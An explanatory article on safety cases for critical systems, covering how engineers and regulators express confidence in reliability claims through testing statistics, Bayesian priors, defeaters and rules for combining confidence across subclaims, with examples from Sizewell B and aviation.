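# Probabilistic and defeater-based confidence in safety cases

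## Safety cases and the question of how far to believe them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write them, as do makers of medical devices such as infusion pumps. Engineers use the same method for other properties, such as security, and call the result an assurance case. A widely quoted definition from the UK Ministry of Defence adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The computer scientist John Rushby quotes it in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020) and remarks that "compelling" and "comprehensible" look like subjective judgments.

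A safety case consists of claims, argument and evidence. Claims are statements about the system that are either true or false. Evidence is the facts that bear on them, such as test results, engineering calculations and operating records, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example claim that the fuel stays intact and so helps contain radioactive material, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Most safety cases branch from a top claim, such as that a reactor is safe to operate, into narrower claims that support it, such as that a protection system will shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. These rest on narrower claims still, until the argument reaches something that somebody measured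 or observed.

The organisation responsible for a system normally writes its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual process, in which a developer prepares the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide.

Older safety rules mostly told engineers what to do, down to drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. That works well as long as new systems resemble old ones. Rushby (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that a British government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Support for this idea grew after explosions killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974 and 167 on the Piper Alpha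 oil platform in the North Sea in 1988. The first of the 106 recommendations from the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, quoted by Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade, though the safety case is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the inquiry made 105 other recommendations. The nuclear industry had begun using safety cases earlier, after the Windscale accident of 1957. Every British nuclear site licence now requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

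A system can have a safety case that is not a good one. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but lost one over Afghanistan in 2006, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found that operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the safety case existed, and that the full version was accessible from a single computer terminal. He also criticised, more generally, cases that argue a system is safe without examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. ONR reprints his list of failings for its inspectors. Its latest rewrite of the guidance, announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), is meant to return to documents that operators use.

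Even a careful safety case falls short of proof, because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size, and nobody knows everything about the setting in which it will run. ONR therefore asks that a safety case show its claims to be true "with appropriate confidence". Engineers disagree about how much confidence is appropriate and whether it can be expressed in numbers at all.

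### Failure rate and confidence

Suppose the claim is that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and they call the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand its probability of failure on demand. This probability describes the system, whereas confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence justify an assessor's belief in the claim, including the 1 in 1,000 figure.

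A system's reliability and an assessor's confidence in it are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as percentages. A system may work 99.9% of the time, and an assessor may be 99% sure that it does. But high confidence does not imply high reliability. An engineer might be almost certain that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10 demands and have no idea whether it fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000. The engineer has the same evidence for both claims, but the second requires far more.

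Professionals also confuse the probability of failure with confidence in that probability. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into "safety integrity levels", each a band of failure probabilities. Level 2, for example, covers systems that fail on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) observe in *Confidence* that people use the levels both for the failure probability and for how sure they are of it, and seem to expect more confidence at the more demanding levels. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the standard does not address how confident anyone should be that a system belongs in its band.

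The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows how weakening a claim can increase confidence in it. The original requirement was that the software in the reactor's primary protection system fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The plant also had a simpler secondary protection system, built in hardware, for which a stronger claim was possible. A review of the wider safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software, and the regulators accepted that figure.

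British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". After Sizewell B, members of an official study group suggested a companion principle, that one should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that the required level has been reached. Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had adopted this principle.

The two quantities reflect two kinds of uncertainty. One is uncertainty in the world, which specialists call aleatory. Software is deterministic, so a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail again whenever those circumstances recur, but nobody can predict when they will. A coolant pump may break down tomorrow or in six years, and the readings it sends to the protection system may or may not be ones that the software mishandles. Even an engineer who knew that the system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands would not know whether it will fail on the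 next one.

The other kind is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world. The failure rate has a definite value, but the engineer does not know that it is 1 in 1,000. It might be 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000. Further testing can reduce this uncertainty, but it cannot settle when the next pump will break. Confidence concerns this second kind of uncertainty, while the failure rate measures the first.

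### A test of 4,603 demands

Suppose a software protection system must shut down a reactor when sensor readings call for it. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Testers simulate 4,603 demands, chosen at random in the proportions that real operation would produce, and the system handles every one correctly. What does this result justify believing about the claim?

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took the example from discussions about a real reactor, where the test consisted of 5,000 demands, although only 4,603 were strictly necessary. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, link the 5,000-demand test to Sizewell B. Littlewood and Wright write that the utility volunteered the test, whereas Bishop and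 Povyakalo write that it was part of a programme the regulator required.

The arithmetic starts from a system that only just falls short of the claim, failing on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. It handles any single demand correctly with probability 0.999. If the demands are independent of one another, it handles two in a row with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and 4,603 in a row with probability

0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01.

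So this system would pass the test about one time in a hundred, and a worse system would pass less often. The test therefore stops at least 99% of the systems that fail on 1 in 1,000 demands or more, which is where the "99%" comes from. The test uses 4,603 demands because that is the smallest number that brings this system's chance of passing down to 1%. For a failure probability p, the chance of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the following.

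| True probability of failure on demand | Chance of 4,603 demands without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

A system twice as good as the claim requires would still fail this test nine times out of ten. A claim of 1 in 10,000 also needs about ten times as many demands as a claim of 1 in 1,000. The most critical systems on airliners are required to have no more than around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that supporting this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years.

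All of this holds only if the simulated demands match real ones in kind and frequency, no test run influences the next, and the testers notice every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo explain why a reactor protection system is a favourable case on these points. It normally resets after each shutdown, so the software starts each demand in the same state. Every simulated fault should trigger a shutdown, so a failure is relatively easy to spot.

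Even if all the assumptions hold, the calculation gives only the probability that a bad system would pass. An assessor needs to know how likely a system that passed is to be bad, so the result does not mean there is a 99% chance that the claim is true.

A hypothetical example with two manufacturers shows how far apart these can be. Every system from the first fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. If it submits 10,000 systems for testing, about 100 will pass, and the claim is false of all of them. Every system from the second fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. If it also submits 10,000, about 6,300 will pass, and the claim is true of all of them. Every pass comes from the same test and carries the same "99%", but an assessor who knew which manufacturer had built a system would know for certain whether the claim was true of it.

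The 99% describes the test procedure. Littlewood and Wright explain this through the upper limit that such a test places on the failure probability. In classical statistics, 99% is the proportion of limits calculated this way that would lie above the true value. They also point out that if testers kept putting a system through fresh runs of 4,603 demands, without ever repairing it, it would eventually pass however bad it was. (The system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.) Nobody would want to trust the system because of such a pass. To get from the test result to a degree of belief in the claim, an assessor needs something more, which in the Bayesian treatment is an explicit statement of what they believed before the test.

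### Two answers

One way to express an assessor's confidence is as a probability. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright hold that confidence is a degree of belief, that probability is the right measure for it, and that risk cannot be properly assessed without it. On this view, the assessor of the protection system should end up saying something like "I am 95% sure that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands", and the 95% should reflect doubts about the assumptions as well as the length of the test. This makes it possible to answer several questions that Bishop and colleagues say had no clear answer at Sizewell B, including how confident the assessor was in the figure of 1 in 1,000 and how confident the regulator needed to be to sign it off. The 95% may be hard to justify, though. Bishop and colleagues concede that the effect of doubtful assumptions is hard to quantify and likely to involve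 expert judgment.

The other answer is a list of doubts, with a record of which ones are still open. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. Rushby compares its role in an argument to that of a hazard in a system. An assessor who works this way looks for defeaters, such as the possibility that the simulator leaves out some kind of demand that occurs in real life, and tries to eliminate each one with evidence or argument. Any that remain stay visible in the case as residual doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed this into a method called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows as reasons for doubt are eliminated. A regulator can see from the resulting report what could still be wrong, which "95%" does not show, but the report leaves open how much the remaining doubts should matter. Bloomfield, a leading advocate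 of the probabilistic answer, now works with Rushby on a method that uses both defeaters and probabilities.

Courts also have to decide whether imperfect evidence entitles them to accept a claim, and legal theorists have long disagreed about whether the standard they apply is a probability. The same problem now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because developers and regulators are considering safety cases for these systems. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to put a number on the confidence that one such case deserved and found it difficult.

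## Confidence as the probability that a claim is true

Bloomfield and colleagues argue for putting a number on confidence because risk assessment requires one. Risk combines the likelihood of a failure with the harm it would do, so an assessor needs a figure for the likelihood, such as a probability of failure on demand. Evidence never fully settles that figure. There may be too few tests, a false assumption behind them, or a mistake in the reasoning, and further work reduces these doubts but rarely removes them. The doubts also affect the risk, because relying on a system that might be much worse than claimed is more dangerous than relying on one that certainly is not. The assessor therefore has to measure the doubts in units that fit into the risk calculation. Bloomfield and colleagues choose probability because it treats test data and expert judgment consistently.

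A small calculation shows how doubt affects risk. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails on 1 in 10. For this engineer, the chance of a failure on the next demand is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

or about 1 in 90. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the possibility that the engineer considers unlikely. A report that gave only the favoured figure of 1 in 1,000 would understate the risk elevenfold.

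In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, a smooth curve represents an expert's belief about a system's failure probability. The expert thinks the most likely value is 0.003, in the middle of safety integrity level 2. The curve is lopsided because a failure probability cannot fall below zero but can be many times higher than expected. If the expert is fairly sure of the figure, the average of the curve is 0.004. If the expert is less sure, and gives the system only a 67% chance of belonging in level 2 or better, the average rises to 0.01, the boundary with level 1, even though the most likely value is still 0.003.

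The authors also ran an experiment with 12 safety experts. They described a safety function from a European nuclear research project, supplied further information on request, let the experts discuss it, and asked for their judgments at each stage. Three experts had serious doubts and gave the system a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it was in level 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied an average failure probability of 0.01. An experiment with 12 people and one system cannot show how experts think in general, and the authors use the result mainly as evidence that lopsided curves are plausible.

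An engineer could accept all this and still deny that doubts can be measured, since there is no obvious frequency with which a particular team misreads a particular requirement. But if the safety calculation for the whole plant then uses 1 in 1,000 anyway, it treats that doubt as zero. The argument is therefore hard to reject where decisions already depend on numerical risk calculations, as they do in nuclear power, and weaker where there are no such calculations.

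### Bayes' rule and the 4,603 demands

Bayes' rule turns a test result into a degree of belief:

P(claim true | test passed) = P(test passed | claim true) × P(claim true) ÷ P(test passed)

The vertical bar means "given". P(claim true) is the assessor's confidence before the test, which statisticians call the prior, and the result on the left is the posterior.

The two manufacturers from the earlier example illustrate the rule. The claim is false for every system from the first manufacturer, and 1% of those systems pass the test. It is true for every system from the second, and 63% of those pass. Suppose an assessor has a system that passed but does not know who built it. If both manufacturers submitted equally many systems, the assessor should be about 98% confident that the claim is true. If the first manufacturer built 99 out of every 100 systems submitted, then about 99 bad systems and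 63 good ones would pass out of 10,000, and the assessor should be 39% confident.

Real assessors face a whole range of possible failure probabilities. A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before any test, it gives a probability of only 0.1% that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is below y becomes

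1 − (1 − y)ⁿ⁺¹,

which for 4,603 demands and y = 1 in 1,000 is 99%. This matches the classical figure almost exactly, although *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that the two kinds of "confidence" have radically different meanings. The exponent n + 1 shows that the uniform prior has the effect of one extra successful test, so 4,602 demands are enough.

Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, noted that the same evidence also justifies 90% confidence in 1 in 2,000 and 50% confidence in roughly 1 in 6,700. The evidence supports any claim, however ambitious, at some level of confidence. Littlewood asked his audience whether they would fly in a plane if the regulator was 0.1% confident that its software met the required standard.

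Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the caution of priors with a high average failure probability deceptive. The uniform prior has an average of one half, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it and calls it generally conservative. However, it gives 99% of its weight to systems that fail on more than 1 in 100 demands, and practically none of those could survive 4,603 tests. Systems that fall slightly short of the claim are more worrying because they sometimes pass, but the uniform prior gives only 0.1% of its weight to failure probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500.

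Suppose a second assessor also gives the claim a prior probability of 0.1%, spread evenly over values below 1 in 1,000, but puts the other 99.9% on a system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. After the same test, this assessor's confidence in the claim is 2%, compared with 99% under the uniform prior. Before the test, the second assessor would have seemed more optimistic, expecting about one failure in 1,000 demands instead of one in two. Confidence after a test depends heavily on how often the assessor thinks the system would fail if the claim were false.

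### Turning doubt into a chance of failure

A plant's safety case covers many subsystems. It is difficult to carry a full curve of belief through the case for each one, and combining several uncertain claims raises further problems. Bishop and colleagues describe a shortcut that people seemed to take at Sizewell B. They treated the weaker figure of 1 in 1,000 as if it were certain because they were reasonably confident in the original figure of 1 in 10,000.

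Whether this is legitimate depends on how confident they were in the stronger claim. Suppose an expert will state only one belief, that the failure probability is below y, and has a doubt x about it. If y is 1 in 10,000 and the expert is 99% confident, x is 0.01. To find the highest chance of failure compatible with this belief, assume the worst on both sides. If the claim is true, the failure probability is at most y. If the claim is false, it could be as high as 1, meaning that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

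(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

Bloomfield and colleagues derived this bound in 2007, and Bishop and colleagues developed it in 2011. An expert who holds the stated belief can use x + y − xy as a conservative value in the wider safety case.

The bound is demanding. To support 1 in 1,000 through a claim of 1 in 10,000, the expert needs

x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001,

which gives x ≈ 0.0009, or 99.91% confidence. An expert who was 99% confident in the stronger claim could support only about 1 in 100. The doubt x and the failure probability y play the same role in the formula, so both have to be smaller than the figure that the safety case requires. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

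Most of the severity comes from assuming that a system that doesn't meet its claim always fails. If the expert could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the worst possible failure probability would be 1 in 100 instead of 1, and 91% confidence in 1 in 10,000 would support a claim of 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of limit but warn that it is harder to defend.

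Tests help in a similar way, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst case for an expert who begins 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000.

| Demands without a failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

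Fifty successful tests reduce the figure about eighteenfold. But no number of tests can bring it below 0.0005, because the expert has expressed no belief about how the possibilities are distributed below that value, and in the worst case they all lie at the top of that range. Bishop and colleagues concede that after a very long run of successes, a real expert would conclude that the system was better than this.

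### What testing alone can support

For the most critical systems, no feasible test is long enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no other information about it. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

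t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires first observing a billion hours without failure, hence the figure of roughly 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

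The requirement of one failure in a billion hours is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini report that it corresponds to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Software may come close to meeting the requirement. In his 2007 talk, Littlewood cited an estimate of about one failure in 10 million hours for each aircraft software system. But that estimate came from years of flying, and a regulator has to decide whether to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers.

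Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose average time to failure grew as engineers repaired it. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure reached by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the common faults early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve the system less.

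A good development process is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product on all n of its previous projects, and nobody had a prior view about how likely it was to succeed. The probability that it succeeds again is then (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product is not reliable enough, and that assumes the new project resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world incorrectly.

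Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer who wants assurance of extreme reliability must hold very strong beliefs before testing, and that these beliefs need a scientific foundation. If the target is an even chance of a million hours without failure and the test lasts only 1,000 hours, the observer must essentially believe before the test that the system meets the target. They doubted that combining all the available evidence would come close to providing the assurance needed.

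### Starting from a belief that there are no faults

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that airliners can be certified because engineers have some confidence, before testing begins, that the software contains no critical faults. Their explanation combines two positions that Bertolino and Strigini (1998) distinguished in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*. The "statistical" camp wants reliability claims to rest on realistic testing or operation, while "perfectionists" want evidence that the software is correct.

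A belief that software has no faults can be easier to defend than a belief that it fails extremely rarely. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who reasons that a program may be completely correct because it is very simple and formally verified. They contrast this expert with one who is sure that a complex program contains faults but thinks its failure probability is minute. It is hard to see what evidence could support the second view before the program has been in use for a long time. Strigini and Povyakalo note that the absence of faults also has the advantage of holding for any period of operation and any mix of demands within the range considered.

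Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst answer. Suppose the only stated belief is a probability θ that the system has no faults. If it does have faults, its failure probability p could be anything. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure on the next one as

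(1 − θ) × average of p(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × average of (1 − p)ⁿ],

where the averages run over the possible values of p for a faulty system.

The quantity p(1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that a faulty system passes all n tests and then fails. It is small when p is large, because such a system would almost certainly have failed a test. It is also small when p is tiny, because such a system hardly ever fails. It is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is just under 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. The average cannot exceed this maximum, and the expression in square brackets is at least θ. So, whatever the assessor believes about faulty systems,

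chance of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − θ) ÷ (θen).

For θ = 0.9 and n = 4,603, this is 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 2.718 × 4,603) ≈ 0.0000089, or about 9 in a million. The belief or the tests alone would give a much higher figure. With θ = 0.9 and no tests, the worst case is a 1 in 10 chance of failure on the first demand. With 4,603 successful tests and a uniform prior, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 217 in a million.

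The worst case depends on the question. The faulty system that gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand is one that fails about once in 4,604 demands. But that system satisfies the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. An assessor who wants the lowest possible confidence in the claim has to imagine a faulty system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000, which gives 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 99.9%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using a prior that is pessimistic for one purpose to calculate other figures.

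The method also suits a gradual introduction. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an airline initially needs assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, and that further experience can then support wider use. They suggest that 10,000 hours of testing, a little over a year, might be adequate for this first stage. If the bound is applied to hours instead of demands, with 95% prior confidence that there are no critical faults, it is about 2 failures in a million hours after such a test. That is about 2,000 times worse than one failure in a billion hours, so much of the plan's safety comes from flying few aircraft at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies the same idea to self-driving vehicles.

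A single failure ruins the argument because it proves that the system has a fault. If the assessor has made no claim about how likely faulty systems are to fail, the worst case is that the system will almost always fail. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since engineers normally withdraw and investigate an apparently perfect safety system when they see it fail. But the method is limited to systems that have a real chance of being perfect. Littlewood says that even in safety-critical industries, one fault per 1,000 lines of code counts as first class. If faults occurred independently at that rate, a program could be no longer than about 100 lines to have a 90% chance of containing none.

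### Are the priors invented?

Critics of Bayesian methods can object that priors are invented, and that a number calculated from an invented number only looks scientific. Strigini and Povyakalo give this objection some support. They write that people tend to judge probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Using a uniform prior to represent ignorance does not solve the problem, because that prior also favours some conclusions over others, as with the 99% and 2% in the earlier example.

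The reply is that a worst-case prior leaves the assessor much less to invent. In the bound above, the assessor chooses only θ. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much an ordinary prior can contribute unnoticed. They took the uniform prior, kept only the total weight it gives each of three ranges of failure probability, and searched for the worst prior with the same three weights. Under the full uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify a 99% probability that the system will handle its next 46 demands. Under the worst-case priors, the same conclusion took about 39,000 to 47,000 demands, depending on the boundaries between the ranges. The shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had justified, had therefore replaced about nine-tenths of the testing that a cautious assessor would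 want.

θ still has to be chosen, and how much the choice matters depends on the claim. For each target, solving the bound for θ gives a value that is high enough after 4,603 demands without a failure.

| Required chance of failure on the next demand | Prior probability of no faults that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 89% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% |

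A developer with 90% prior confidence and a sceptical regulator with only 10% can reach the same decision about the figure that regulators accepted at Sizewell B. The same disagreement would matter a great deal for a claim of 1 in 100,000. For a claim of 1 in a billion, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, so the objection holds almost in full. Worst-case reasoning therefore answers the objection best for modest claims, which testing can nearly support by itself.

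An assessor can look for evidence about θ in the record of earlier products from the same process. If the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule applies, eight fault-free products out of eight would justify 90% confidence, and 98 out of 98 would justify 99%. But nobody can know that the earlier products were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without trouble. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing "no faults" with "a failure probability very close to zero", which better matches what the record can support but makes the mathematics slightly harder. They acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and think companies with good internal records are best placed to use the approach.

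### What an assessor still has to judge

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they do not influence one another, and that the testers notice every failure. These assumptions are harder to defend for an AI model that may react to the test, but they can fail for ordinary software too. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation, but the assessor must still decide how much doubt to include.

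*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a method for applying evidence about a self-driving vehicle from one setting to another, such as from autumn and winter to spring and summer. The assessor has to make a similar judgment about the probability that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. Comparing how often hazardous situations arise in each season can help the assessor estimate this probability.

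If an assessor doubts that the testers notice failures, good test results can lower the assessor's confidence in a system. Littlewood described a model in which an assessor begins 99.6% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. After more than 17,000 tests without a reported failure, that confidence falls to 67%. Such a long run of successes could mean that the system is excellent or that the program checking its answers is defective. The assessor also believes that defective checkers and defective systems tend to occur together, so becoming more suspicious of the checker makes the assessor more suspicious of the system. Littlewood was not sure that real assessors would hold such beliefs, but he found it difficult to rule out.

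## How confidence in the parts becomes confidence in the whole

A large safety case may cite hundreds of pieces of evidence. An assessor may be able to put a probability on each claim that the evidence directly supports, such as 95% for a claim supported by a set of tests and 90% for one supported by a code review. But a regulator has to judge the top claim, which a single test usually doesn't address. The assessor therefore needs a rule for combining confidence in several narrower claims, or subclaims, into confidence in the claim above them, and applies it level by level up to the top.

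Confidence in a claim depends heavily on the rule used to combine confidence in its subclaims. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider a claim with three subclaims, in which the assessor has confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Their rules give confidence in the claim ranging from 0.55 to 0.997.

The system in the earlier example fails on 1 in 1,000 demands if the engineer is right and on 1 in 10 if the engineer is wrong. Its chance of failure on the next demand would be about 1 in 770 at a confidence of 0.997 and about 1 in 22 at a confidence of 0.55.

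### Two arguments for the same claim

The simplest example is a claim supported by two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, report that the Sizewell B software safety case had two legs. A British defence standard suggested a logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other. This is like giving a plant two protection systems, so that one can work when the other fails.

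Bloomfield and Littlewood show why one leg may not be enough. Take the test of 4,603 demands, and suppose that it leaves a 1% doubt about the claim if its assumptions hold. The assessor is 99% sure that they do hold, and cautiously treats the claim as false if they do not. The total doubt is then

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0199,

or about twice the original figure. Further testing can shrink the first term but not the second, so no number of successful tests can raise confidence above 99%. A proof has a different weakness, its reliance on a correct specification, so each leg might make up for a weakness in the other.

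If two independent legs of an argument each give 90% confidence, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and confidence rises to 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think the legs of real arguments are unlikely to be independent. They cite a study of physicists, who routinely check one another's work but were still overconfident about their measurements of physical constants for more than a century. In theory, dependence could also raise confidence above 99%, if an engineer who knows the weaknesses of one leg designs the other to avoid them.

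### How favourable evidence can lower confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to study the combination of testing and proof. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which, together with the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule to them. Their network includes the system's failure probability, the correctness of the specification, the outcomes of the test and the proof, and the correctness of the "oracle", whatever the testers use to judge whether an output is right. Twelve numbers represent an expert's beliefs about how these are related.

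They concentrated on the case in which the system passes every test and the proof succeeds. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt left by the test to a third. But they also found that adding a completely favourable second leg can leave an expert less confident than the first leg alone would.

This can happen because both legs depend on the specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle may contain the same mistake and accept wrong outputs. Suppose also that wrong specifications tend to leave out the difficult cases, so it is easier to prove that a program meets a wrong specification than a correct one. A successful proof is then a reason to suspect the specification, and therefore the oracle and the test result.

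In a hypothetical example of 1,000 systems, 900 have a correct specification and 100 have a wrong one. When the specification is correct, nearly every system that falls short of the claim fails the test, and the proof succeeds for 30% of the systems that meet the claim and none of those that fall short. When the specification is wrong, every system passes the test and the proof succeeds for 90% of them.

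| Specification and claim | All systems | Pass the test | Pass the proof | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification, claim true | 800 | 800 | 240 | 240 |
| Correct specification, claim false | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, claim true | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong specification, claim false | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| **Share for which the claim is true** | **85%** | **94.3%** | **86.4%** | **86.4%** |

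Either the test result or the successful proof alone increases confidence from the initial 85%. But an assessor who has seen the test result and then learns that the proof succeeded should lower their confidence from 94.3% to 86.4%, because the proof's success rules out most of the good systems with correct specifications and leaves nearly all of those with wrong ones.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that produce this effect. The possibility still matters for any general rule, because an assessor cannot detect the effect from the two separate figures of 94.3% and 86.4% without asking what the two legs have in common.

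### Adding doubts and multiplying confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby developed their rules for Assurance 2.0, a method in which assessors look for defeaters and check the logic of an argument before calculating probabilities. Their original approach, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), treated a claim as true only if all its subclaims were true, and offered two ways to calculate confidence in the claim.

One is to add the doubts. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The chance that at least one subclaim is false cannot exceed the sum of these, 0.45, so confidence in the claim is at least 0.55. This holds however the subclaims depend on one another. (If the doubts add up to more than 1, the rule gives a confidence of zero.)

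The other way is to multiply the confidences, which gives 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. This is correct if the subclaims are independent.

Confidence in the top claim falls quickly as an argument grows, whether it is calculated by multiplying the confidence in each subclaim or by adding up the doubts. With 100 independent subclaims, each held with 99% confidence, multiplying gives 37%, while the doubts add up to 100% and leave zero confidence. A similar problem arises in court when a party must prove several things to win. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. They say both always give very low confidence in the top claim and take little account of how the argument works.

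### Counting the concerns that each subclaim removes

Their new approach starts from all the scenarios that could be real, given what the assessor knows. The assessor gives each scenario a probability. Confidence in a claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is true. A scenario in which the claim is false is called a "concern". A subclaim supports the claim by eliminating some of the concerns, and the combined confidence depends on how much overlap there is between the concerns that different subclaims eliminate.

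Their main example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in operation. Such code is dangerous because a fault might cause it to run, with unpredictable results. One subclaim rests on testing and another on static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it. Testing eliminates 95% of the concerns and static analysis 90%. If the two are independent, static analysis also eliminates 90% of the 5% that testing left, so the remaining doubt is

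0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

and confidence is 99.5%. This is the rule for diverse support, and it multiplies doubts instead of confidences. In the example with three subclaims, it gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.997.

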